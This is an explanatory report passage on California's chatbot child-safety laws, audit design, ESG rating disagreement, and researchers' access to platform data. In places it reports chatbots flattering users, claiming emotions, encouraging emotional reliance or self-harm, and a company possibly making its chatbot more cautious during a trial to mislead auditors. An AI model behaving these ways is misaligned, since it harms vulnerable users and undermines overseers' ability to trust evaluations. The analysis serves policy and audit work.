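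California's legislature unanimously passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, modeled on the British code. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect. A federal court blocked the whole act in 2023. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted most of that block in 2024, but the lower court blocked the whole act again in March 2025. The Ninth Circuit narrowed the second block as well on March 12, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

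Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out what the ruling left in place:

| Duty | Status after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Assess risks to children before launch and plan how to reduce them | Blocked as a likely free-speech violation |
| Avoid "materially detrimental" uses of children's data; meet a "best interests" test for some other uses | Blocked as too vague |
| Avoid dark patterns that lead children to harm their privacy or "well-being" | Blocked as too vague |
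| Estimate users' ages, or protect everyone as if they were children | No longer blocked; the lower court will look at more evidence |
| High-privacy defaults, child-friendly notices, tracking signals, reporting tools | No longer blocked |

Both sides announced a victory. NetChoice counted five of the six provisions it had challenged as still blocked, while the privacy group EPIC, looking at the act as a whole, described the block as largely reversed in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). Neither could be sure when California would enforce the rest of the act. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the state had agreed to hold off during an earlier challenge and might do so again.

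An auditor could check most of the surviving duties by opening an account, but the duties that depended on wellbeing or best interests did not survive. California had argued that family courts already apply a best-interests test, but as Cooley explains, a family judge decides about one child after hearing the facts, whereas a company would have to decide in advance for children as a group.

The court objected to vagueness, much as an auditor would object to an undefined wellbeing claim. A law could be less vague if it named a questionnaire, a group of children and a time period, but lawmakers would then have to defend their choice of questionnaire.

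### The free-speech objection

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against risk assessments on different grounds. It agreed with NetChoice that the duty to assess harm was likely unconstitutional because it compels companies to speak and turns them into censors. A company that must write down whether its service exposes children to harmful material has to take a position on what is harmful. It then has a strong incentive to remove anything doubtful, including lawful material that adults want to read.

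The state could require assessments of design alone, but this would work less well for chatbots than for features such as notifications. A company can work out whether notifications at 2 a.m. keep children awake without judging anything the children read. But a chatbot's main product is words, so assessing how it affects lonely children largely means assessing what it tells them.

The courts may treat a chatbot's words differently from a newspaper's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis, argues that the state can restrict an AI system operating on its own. It cites a Florida judge who rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let a wrongful-death case go ahead, though the case later settled and there is no authoritative ruling. Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) reports that in August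 2026 a judge declined to block a separate California law on addictive feeds, reasoning that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' interests and not free speech.

The objection to compelled speech doesn't apply when a company volunteers for an audit, but companies that expect to fail probably won't volunteer.

### Adam's Law: the rules for chatbots

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It required operators to disclose that their chatbots are AI where users might be misled, to have procedures for handling suicidal users, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which replaces the rules for minors with much more detailed ones. Most of the new rules take effect on July 1, 2027.

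Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. Companies must either determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. A company that keeps children out has few other duties. The law therefore doesn't protect a lonely 60-year-old widower unless his chatbot's maker gives all its users the children's protections.

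The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for children that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot doesn't carry over what it learned in earlier conversations. Users aged 16 and 17 can still reopen saved conversations, as long as the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts no more than an hour.
- Total chatting time is no more than two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots.

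Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of behaviours. An auditor would find some of them much easier to test than others:

| The chatbot should not | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Test messages |
| Express romantic interest in the child | Long simulated conversations |
| Discourage breaks, or suggest the child needs to come back often | Farewells from a child's account |
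| Ask for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship | Test conversations and purchase screens |
| Encourage self-harm, drinking, drug use or disordered eating | Simulated crises and clinicians to grade the answers |
| Encourage reliance on it for emotional support | A scoring guide that separates support from reliance |
| Use praise out of proportion to the context | A scoring guide and several graders |

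Because the rule requires only "reasonable measures", one transcript in which a chatbot tells a child that it loves them wouldn't prove that the company broke the law. The company could answer that it trained the model not to do this, tested it and fixed faults promptly. The auditor therefore has to judge the company's process as well as the chatbot's behaviour, and decide how much effort was enough.

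### Dark patterns and autonomy

The law defines a dark pattern as a design choice with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". An auditor would need evidence of this effect, but wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate children.

Suppose a company puts its time-limit setting behind five menus. The auditor could randomly give 200 parents either that design or a plain one and ask them to lower the limit. If, say, 90% succeed with the plain design and 50% with the company's, the company's design has clearly impaired their choice. The law doesn't require this experiment, but from 2028 companies must test every two years whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Few other parts of the law require companies to collect evidence from users.

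However, the ban covers only the design of the features and controls that the law requires, not the conversation itself. A June 2026 draft would have applied almost the same autonomy test to the chatbot's answers, banning any so "excessively sycophantic" that they were likely to impair a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, business groups objected that the definition was subjective. A startup group argued that it was too vague to obey and might violate the First Amendment.

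The final law bans disproportionate praise instead. This rule is easier to audit because graders can look for praise in a transcript without working out how it affected anyone's judgement. But it covers only part of the problem that Cheng and colleagues found, since a chatbot can take a teenager's side in every quarrel without praising them.

### What the auditor examines

Adam's Law defines a child safety audit as an independent assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" a company needs to comply. The auditor reports whether the company has set up suitable policies and followed them. The report must also describe what the company did about the risks it found and include the company's records of testing whether those measures worked.

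Those test records are the closest thing the audit has to evidence of results. They might show that a new filter cut harmful answers in simulated conversations by 80%. But the auditor doesn't have to repeat the test, contact any children or find out whether their lives have changed.

Companies that let children use their chatbots must complete the first audit by January 1, 2029, or before releasing their first chatbot if that is later, and another every two years after that. They also need an audit before releasing a major update, but only if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. A company that overlooks a danger, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in April 2025, therefore avoids the extra audit.

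The auditor has a right to all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit. To protect trade secrets, security or privacy, the company may require the auditor to read it on the premises, and may restrict taking notes, copying documents or removing them. These limits might be tolerable for checking a crisis policy but would seriously hinder reanalysing a dataset. The law grants access to documentation but does not mention live systems or users.

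Few people will see the full report, so parents will have to rely mostly on the company's summary to learn what the auditor found. The company sends a summary to the state's attorney general within 30 business days and posts a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, must keep it confidential, and may receive it with trade secrets and private details blacked out.

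Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit. This spares start-ups a large expense but probably also exempts most specialist companion apps. In the Singapore tests by Liao and colleagues, Character.AI and Replika did far worse than ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whose makers are much larger.

### Two versions of the audit section

The legislature passed two versions of the audit section because it was also considering AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors in general. The first version applies if AB 1405 takes effect by January 1, 2027, and the second if it doesn't. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on September 9, 2026. California laws normally take effect the following January, so the first version should apply.

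The timetable, access rules and revenue threshold are the same in both versions. The fallback version also contains its own rules on auditors' independence, and requires the report to explain the audit's methods, list the people involved and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor would have to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

AB 1405 covers some of the same ground, partly through a public registry of AI auditors. Its reports must explain the audit's scope and limitations, including gaps in the auditor's access, and contain a signed statement that the auditor followed the law. The bill doesn't mention perjury, but the requirement to describe gaps could be more useful than the threat of perjury, because an honest auditor who saw too little can say so in the report. However, the report goes to the company, whose public summary doesn't have to mention those gaps.

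AB 1405 doesn't bar unregistered auditors until January 1, 2029, the deadline for the first audits. A company that finishes its first audit in 2028 could use an unregistered auditor, and the detailed independence rules apply only to registered ones.

### What the drafts would have required

Before Adam's Law, early versions of California's SB 243 included a third-party audit of chatbots, but legislators removed it after companies objected to the cost and the risk of exposing proprietary information, according to the trade group TechNet, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes.

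OpenAI later backed audits. It joined Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which would have required independent audits and sent the reports to the state. They dropped it after other child-safety and technology groups criticised both the measure and OpenAI's part in writing it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) shows that an early draft of Adam's Law called for yearly audits, and so did the June draft. By September the requirements were much lighter:

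| | June 2026 draft | Final law, with AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year, starting 180 days after the attorney general issued audit rules | By January 2029, then every two years, plus some major updates |
| Standards for audits | Set by the attorney general | Recognised industry standards, where they exist |
| Auditor's certification | Left to the attorney general's rules | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
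| Full report | Sent to the attorney general | Available to the attorney general for cause |
| Researchers | Access to combined, anonymised audit data, and possibly to confidential reports | No access |
| Public reporting by the state | A yearly report on the audits | None |

Industry groups had called the audits burdensome and ineffective and complained that European law had produced a continuous loop of auditing. The two-year cycle was an industry idea, but the campaign group Oakland Privacy had recommended it too. A thorough audit every two years could easily be better than a rushed one every year, although a chatbot may change many times between audits.

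The loss of researchers' access is harder to defend on those grounds. Outsiders could have used combined data from several companies to compare how often particular safeguards failed.

The June draft also would have required companies to use "empirical data from actual use" in their risk assessments. The final law instead requires a summary of whatever evaluations the company has done and a high-level account of its methods. A company could meet that requirement with evaluations that used only simulated users.

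Some changes weakened the bill, but others strengthened it. The June draft would have banned push notifications only at certain hours, while the final law requires them to be off unless a parent turns them on. The final list of behaviours also includes romantic interest and encouraging emotional reliance, which the committee's account of the June draft does not mention.

### Would children be better off?

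Supporters can make the case for design rules by showing that some chatbot behaviours are dangerous and that companies can prevent them, without proving that a chatbot improves anyone's life. Nobody should have to run a trial to justify stopping a chatbot from encouraging a 13-year-old to starve herself. Rules are also more practical for dealing with rare disasters, which all but the very largest trials would miss. An auditor can check within days whether a crisis procedure exists and works in simulations.

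The rules also give companies a reason to act before anyone gets hurt. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over breaches of the main safety rules.

TechNet, whose members would have to pay for mandatory outside audits, argues that these audits don't necessarily produce better safety outcomes than good internal evaluation. The point is still fair, and the evidence from Britain, Europe and California doesn't settle it, because the audits there haven't measured what happened to children.

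A company can also follow every rule without making its users any happier. For example, a lonely 15-year-old who has stopped going to football practice might talk to a chatbot for two 50-minute sessions every evening. The chatbot might never flirt, flatter or pretend to be human, and might regularly remind her that it is an AI. The company would then have complied with the law, and an auditor would have no reason to mention her. She could also exceed two hours by switching to another company's chatbot, because each company counts only the time spent on its own.

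Some of the rules could even do harm. A chatbot that doesn't retain previous conversations may be less likely to create a strong attachment, but it may also fail to detect a child's gradual decline. A child who knows that the company might alert a parent may be safer in an emergency, or may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. Lawmakers had to choose without good evidence on either question.

The law could help produce that evidence. Researchers could survey teenagers in California and in other states before and after July 2027, and see whether loneliness, sleep or time with friends changed more in California. As in a staggered product release, the states without the rules would serve as the comparison group. This would work only if those states didn't adopt similar rules at the same time, and Colorado already has its own chatbot law. Companies might also find it simpler to give every American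 teenager the California settings, leaving no comparison group.

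## Why do ESG ratings of the same company disagree?

An audit of a children's chatbot could produce 50 findings, but most parents would rather have one grade. Investors already get such grades from firms that rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, such as their carbon emissions, working conditions and board make-up. Like wellbeing auditors, ESG raters have to turn a broad idea of doing good into something they can measure, and they often disagree about the same company.

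### Who buys ESG ratings

Banks, insurers and fund managers use ESG ratings to choose investments and judge risks. These investors usually pay for the ratings, although some companies pay to be rated. Credit raters, by contrast, get most of their income from the companies they rate.

Some ESG ratings estimate how far environmental and social problems threaten a company's finances, some estimate how much the company helps or harms the world, and some do both. The difference would matter for chatbots too, because insurance against lawsuits would make a company a safer investment without making its chatbot any safer for users.

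### How far six raters disagreed

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared 2014 ratings of 924 companies by KLD, Moody's ESG, MSCI, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics. The correlation between two raters' scores would be 1 if they agreed perfectly and about 0 if their scores were unrelated. For overall scores, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores. Other raters gave below-average scores to some companies in Sustainalytics' top 10%.

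Credit raters agree far more than ESG raters do. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between credit raters at 0.99, after converting the letter grades in an older dataset into numbers. Credit raters all estimate the chance that a borrower will fail to pay, using accounts that follow well-established rules. Anyone can later check whether the borrower paid. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since the main credit raters gave top grades to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

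Auditing a claim that an app raises average WHO-5 wellbeing scores by 5 points in eight weeks is fairly similar to rating a company's credit, because two competent auditors would look for the same thing. If the claim is that the app "supports human flourishing", the audit is much more like an ESG rating, since the auditors might disagree about what to look for.

### Two raters and two chatbots

Suppose two raters, North and South, grade two chatbots, A and B, out of 100. (The numbers are invented.) North averages two scores. A gets 90 for its answers to users in crisis and 60 for privacy, while B gets 70 for each, so A wins by 75 to 70. South would get the same result by doing the same things, but any one of three changes puts B ahead:

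| What South does differently | Kind of difference | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 75 | 70 |
| Also counts users' loneliness, on which A gets 30 and B gets 90 | Scope | 60 | 77 |
| Grades the company's written crisis policy instead of the chatbot's answers, and gives A 60 and B 80 | Measurement | 60 | 75 |
| Makes privacy 80% of the total | Weights | 66 | 70 |

A reader who has all the separate scores can remove the difference in weights by applying their own. They can also remove the difference in scope, either by ignoring loneliness or by adding South's loneliness scores to North's total. But if North scores A at 90 for crisis handling and South scores it at 60, the reader can't settle the disagreement by recalculating. Somebody has to find out whether test messages or policy documents better reflect what happens to users in a crisis.

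### Splitting up the disagreement

Real raters differ in all three ways. To separate these differences, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each rater gave each category. The estimated formulas explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the raters' actual scores, so they were mostly good approximations.

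For each pair of raters, the researchers divided the difference between the two ratings into three parts:

difference = scope + measurement + weights

The scope part comes from categories that only one of the two raters covers. The researchers found the measurement part by applying the same weights to both raters' scores in the categories they share, so any remaining gap had to come from the scores themselves. The weights part is the remainder. On average across the 15 pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. Getting every rater to adopt the same weights would therefore reduce the disagreement very little.

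These percentages make scope and measurement look more distinct than they are. If one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases, Berg and colleagues count this as a difference in measurement, but the raters may care about different things. An alternative statistical method gave scope and measurement about equal shares of the disagreement, and weights still mattered little.

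Other disagreements are harder to justify. Scores for whether a company's chief executive also chairs the board correlated at only 0.59, though this should be easy to check. On indigenous rights, companies that scored well with Sustainalytics tended to score badly with Refinitiv.

### The rater effect

A rater that gives a company a good score in one category tends to give it good scores in the others. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, known in psychology as the halo effect. After accounting for the company and the category, they found that the combination of rater and company explained another 15% of the variation in category scores.

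They suggest two possible causes. Raters may assign each analyst a set of companies instead of a set of subjects, so one person's general impression of a company can affect all its scores. Some raters also won't give a company a good score on a subject if it leaves the relevant question unanswered, however well it performs, so a company that skips many questions gets low scores on many subjects.

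Chatbot raters could easily have the same problem. Someone who has just read a chatbot's warm, thoughtful reply to a grieving user may rate the company's data handling too generously. Averaging that person's scores over more categories wouldn't help, because the good impression would raise all of them. Giving each category to a different grader and hiding the product's name would work better, although graders might still recognise a chatbot by its style.

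### More disclosure and rewritten scores

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, so publishing more information may not bring ratings closer together. The published version reports the same pattern when new rules forced companies to disclose, so it isn't just that controversial companies choose to publish more. Perhaps this is because raters with little information fall back on similar assumptions, whereas detailed information gives them more to interpret. This isn't a good argument for secrecy, since raters may agree perfectly about a company they know nothing about.

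Christensen and his co-authors also found that raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. If the same is true of chatbots, raters who want to look consistent with one another have a reason to grade crisis policies instead of whether users are better off.

Raters can also change old scores. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017 as downloaded in September 2018 and again in September 2020. Between those dates, Refinitiv announced a new method and applied it to past years. The median score in the later download was 18% lower, and only 70% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. Companies with high environmental and social scores went on to have better stock returns in the rewritten data, but not in the original data that investors had at the time.

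The researchers argue that Refinitiv had an incentive to strengthen this link, because investors prefer ratings that predict returns. They also found that 86% of the old scores changed again within six weeks in early 2021, without any announcement, although the underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies. A spokesperson for Refinitiv rejected the allegation of unannounced changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*

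A chatbot rater will need to update its tests every year, and rescoring old chatbot versions with the new tests could make a company's progress look bigger or smaller than it was. Publishing the original scores next to the new ones would take almost no effort.

### Greenwashing cases about process

Investment firms have also misled customers about their own use of ESG research. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined an investment adviser owned by BNY Mellon $1.5 million for implying that every investment in certain funds had gone through an ESG quality review, when some had not. Later that year, Goldman Sachs' asset management business paid $4 million, partly because staff had filled in many ESG questionnaires after choosing the investments, although the firm's policy required them to do so beforehand. In 2023 a US subsidiary of the German asset manager DWS paid $19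 million over misleading statements about how it built ESG factors into its research. All three settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

All of these cases concerned process claims. The SEC compared what the firms said they did with what their records showed, and did not have to decide whether the funds were good for the world. A regulator could disprove the claim that "clinicians review every update" in the same way, by finding one update that no clinician had reviewed.

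### What the EU requires and leaves alone

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which began to apply on July 2, 2026, generally requires ESG raters to have authorisation to operate in the EU. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them and can inspect and fine them. Raters that were already in business had until November 2 to apply, according to the law firm Linklaters.

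The regulation is mostly about transparency and conflicts of interest. Raters have to:

- publish their methods, their main assumptions and the limits of their information;
- state whether a rating covers risks to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both;
- disclose the weights if they combine environmental, social and governance scores into one;
- let a rated company check the data for factual errors, without giving it any influence over the method or the result;
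- keep consulting and auditing in separate legal entities.

However, the regulation by design leaves raters to decide what to count and how to measure it. The rules therefore mainly expose differences in weights, which cause the least disagreement. The right to correct factual errors, such as who chairs a board, might help with measurement, but it's too early to tell whether ratings have moved closer together.

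Non-profits that publish free ESG ratings for non-commercial purposes are exempt from the regulation. A similar regulation for chatbot ratings, with the same exemption, could leave out some of the best-known raters of products for young people.

### Ratings of products for young people

In February 2026 Meta, TikTok, Snap, YouTube and other companies agreed to let a programme called Safe Online Standards grade how well they protect teenagers' mental health. Its roughly two dozen standards cover subjects such as policy, product functions and governance. The companies submit documents, and a panel gives each platform one of three grades, according to 9to5Mac. The programme's leader told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the tech industry hadn't funded the programme's development. But Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system* notes that the Mental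 Health Coalition, which runs the programme, has worked extensively with Meta.

The Cybersafety Research Center instead tested 86 safety features on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Only 35 both worked as described and were realistic for young people to find and use, according to Politis' *Social Media Child Safety Tools Often Fail to Deliver, Study Finds*. A platform could therefore get a good grade for its documents and a bad one for its features, much as chatbot A did well on North's crisis test and badly on South's.

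Singapore's media regulator, the IMDA, graded six social media platforms in four areas. TikTok had the highest overall score, although it did less well at handling users' reports of harmful content, according to Singapore Law Watch. A parent whose child is being bullied might care almost entirely about how a platform handles reports, and would need to see that score separately.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rates the product on eight principles and overall. On the principles, the product got two ratings of "unacceptable risk", four of "high" and two of "moderate". If these levels are equal steps, the average is "high", but the overall rating is "unacceptable". The overall rating is presumably stricter because ChatGPT fell short of the 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms that Common Sense Media treats as "Red Lines". This weighting is sensible,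 since good privacy settings can't make up for failing to recognize that a teenager is suicidal.

Tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts gave different results on new and older accounts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. Alerts arrived for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so a rater who used only those accounts might have concluded that the alerts worked. OpenAI objected that the testing didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Outsiders could settle at least part of this dispute by repeating the tests on both kinds of account.

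### A benchmark of human flourishing

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the faith-focused technology company Gloo released in 2025, scores chatbots' answers on seven aspects of a good life, including close relationships, happiness, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. The total is the geometric mean of the seven scores, calculated by multiplying them and taking the seventh root. One very low score therefore reduces the total more than it would reduce an ordinary average.

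Suppose one chatbot scores 90 on everything except faith, where it scores 30, and another scores 78 on everything. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Way of combining the scores | 90s, with 30 for faith | 78s throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 81 | 78 |
| Geometric mean | 77 | 78 |
| Either mean, leaving out faith | 90 | 78 |

A company could reasonably defend any of these rows, and would probably prefer the one in which its chatbot ranks first. None of the rows could show that users flourish, because the benchmark only grades chatbot answers.

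### Is disagreement harmless if raters publish their methods?

Defenders of varied ratings can argue that people have different values. A religious parent may want a chatbot's treatment of faith to count, while a secular parent may not, and each can choose a suitable rater if the methods are public. The EU similarly reasons that a variety of methods serves different users and promotes competition. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) also oppose standardising ESG ratings, because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate.

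This argument works well for scope and weights, where Berg and colleagues accept that raters can legitimately differ. It is much weaker for measurement. Parents can disagree about how much parental alerts matter, but whether an alert arrived doesn't depend on their values. Publishing a method doesn't resolve a disagreement about measurement unless outsiders can also see the raw data, which most ESG raters don't share.

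Disagreement also helps companies that advertise only their best rating. Suppose six raters' scores follow a bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.54, the ESG average. For a company of average underlying quality, the best of the six will typically be this far above average:

1.27 × √(1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.86 standard deviations

Here 1.27 is the expected highest value among six independent draws. An average company could therefore usually advertise a score better than about 80% of its competitors', even if all six raters were honest and published their methods.

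People with different values can still share measurements. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt wants to keep under-16s off social media, whereas Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher, thinks it can benefit some teenagers. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) describes their joint plan for a regular, independent survey of the harms that American teenagers experience on each platform. Like other observational comparisons, the survey couldn't show by itself that a platform caused the harm. Raters of chatbots could also share a survey and each apply their own weights to the results.

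## What data would an auditor need?

How much data an auditor needs depends on the claim. If two raters disagree about whether a chatbot's parental alerts work, they could settle the question with the company's records of which alerts it sent. Companies hold most data of this kind and usually decide who sees it, but for some claims they may never have collected the right data.

### Levels of access

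There are eight kinds of access, listed here roughly from the easiest to get to the hardest:

1. The public product. The auditor opens ordinary accounts and sends test messages.
2. A testing interface. The auditor can send thousands of messages automatically, try older versions, and switch safety filters on and off.
3. Policies and documents, such as contracts, release checklists and training records, along with interviews of the staff who wrote them. This is the level that Adam's Law gives auditors of children's chatbots.
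4. Usage logs, which record when each account was active, for how long, and on which version, but not what anyone wrote.
5. Conversation content.
6. Past internal experiments, such as A/B tests.
7. The power to run a new experiment, for example with a holdout group.
8. Outcomes collected from users independently of the company. The auditor contacts a random sample of users, including people who have left, and asks about their mood and their friends.

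Having data at a higher level doesn't give an auditor the data at the levels before it. Fréget and colleagues measured outcomes for thousands of French adults without any company's help, but an auditor with a copy of every ChatGPT conversation would still know little about how users spend their free time.

| Claim | Least access that could refute it | Least access that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
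| Process: "Clinicians review every update" | Documents showing one update without a review | Documents for every update, plus interviews with the clinicians |
| Behaviour: "Names a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide" | Public product | Public product, for the situations tested |
| Behaviour: "Reminds users to take breaks in long sessions" | Public product | Usage logs |
| Behaviour: "Leaves relationship decisions to users" | Public product | Random sample of real conversations |
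| Outcome of a feature: "Our check-ins reduce loneliness" | Past internal experiment | Past experiment that measured loneliness, or a new one |
| Outcome of the product: "Users become less lonely" | Independent trial | Independent trial with people like the product's customers |
| Autonomy: "People use it only as much as they want to" | Usage logs, plus what users say they intended | The same, for a random sample that includes people who left |
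| Safety: "Nobody has come to serious harm" | One well-documented case | None of the eight |

For existing users, the auditor also needs a contact list, because without one the auditor cannot reach people who have deleted the app.

### Why past experiments matter most

Large companies constantly run randomised experiments on their users. Unlike most academic trials, these cover ordinary users who aren't paid to take part. Outsiders can't reconstruct the experiments because they don't know which users got which version of the product. The company may also have seen a bad result and kept it to itself.

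A lawsuit by US school districts accuses Meta of withholding unfavorable research about its products. In 2020, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happens when people leave Facebook, in a project called Mercury. People who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others, according to internal Meta documents described in court filings (Carrier Management, 2025). The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and didn't publish the findings. An earlier version of the story, in The Jakarta Post (2025), said the project also covered Instagram, but the result it quotes is only about Facebook. Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* reports a further allegation that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

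Meta denies the allegations and says it stopped the study because the method was flawed (ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research after it found ‘evidence’*). Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could keep participants' expectations from affecting the results. "Unfortunately, they did not," Stone wrote, as quoted by Legal Reader.

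This is a reasonable objection, since participants knew they had left Facebook. But it applies equally to most trials in which people felt better after getting a chatbot, and companies rarely discard those trials. Allcott and colleagues later also found a small improvement, using a control group that left for a week too.

An auditor with access to the project in 2020 could have checked, without relying on either side's account, whether Meta wrote down its test for expectation effects before or after seeing the results, and whether it applied the same standard to studies with favorable results. The public learned of the project five years later, through litigation.

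An auditor should ask for a list of every experiment, including abandoned ones, and compare it with the software records that show which users got which version. Those records are harder to edit than a folder of reports.

Many of the experiments won't have measured wellbeing. When OpenAI tested the update that made ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025, it looked at ratings and return visits. But if a company has kept two groups of users on different versions for a few months, an auditor can still survey both. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 answers per group. If 5% of people reply, the auditor needs to invite 126,000 people per group. ChatGPT easily has enough users for that, but most companion apps don't.

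### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides the strongest existing right to company data. It lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Its examples of data researchers can request include users' engagement histories and the results of A/B tests, which an auditor of outcome claims would want most. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also request data the catalogues leave out. A company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, although it can ask for stricter conditions.

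On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which brought it under these rules and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT this covers, because the designation is based on its 159.1 million EU search users, while most people use ChatGPT to chat, which doesn't always involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, conversations that don't involve a search could fall outside the rules.

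Article 40 limits wellbeing audits in other ways. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. An ordinary auditing firm therefore wouldn't qualify, although firms that carry out the Act's yearly audits have a separate right to data under Article 37. The research must also concern risks, so a team couldn't request data simply to confirm that ChatGPT makes people happier. It could study whether ChatGPT makes them lonelier, which would use much the same data and could find either result. Article 40 doesn't cover Replika and other small apps.

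Getting approval is hard. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how their team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened in October 2025. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. The team hadn't even proved that its members worked at universities, because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi took much of the blame and concluded that researchers need their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, because Article 40 is a legal procedure. A request for conversations about suicide would presumably face closer scrutiny.

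Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries.

Enforcement has gone further for public data, which researchers can request without vetting. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to open its public data to Democracy Reporting International, a research group (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In July the Commission gave X six months to carry out a plan for transparency and researchers' access (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). These precedents won't help much with chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people talk to them in private.

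### Donated conversations and partnerships

Users can give researchers their own chat histories without asking the company. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* describes an analysis of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of those who had fallen into delusional spirals believed their chatbot was sentient. Such logs can show how a delusion develops over weeks, but these can't show how common delusions are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed. Donors may be unusual even in a general survey, since only about a fifth of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2025 donated their chats.

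Partnerships between companies and academics can provide far more data. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with about two dozen researchers on experiments inside Facebook and Instagram, including the one by Allcott and colleagues. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some platforms favour a similar model, in which researchers state hypotheses and the company tests them. It also describes a later independent analysis, which found that the election research didn't reveal that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election. As a result, the platforms looked better at curbing misinformation than they normally were.

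The researchers could have been honest and still got a misleading result. A chatbot company could also cause a misleading result by making its product more cautious during a trial, so an auditor needs a log of every change made during the study. The Commission's 2025 rules say companies should provide such changelogs to vetted researchers.

### Protecting users' privacy

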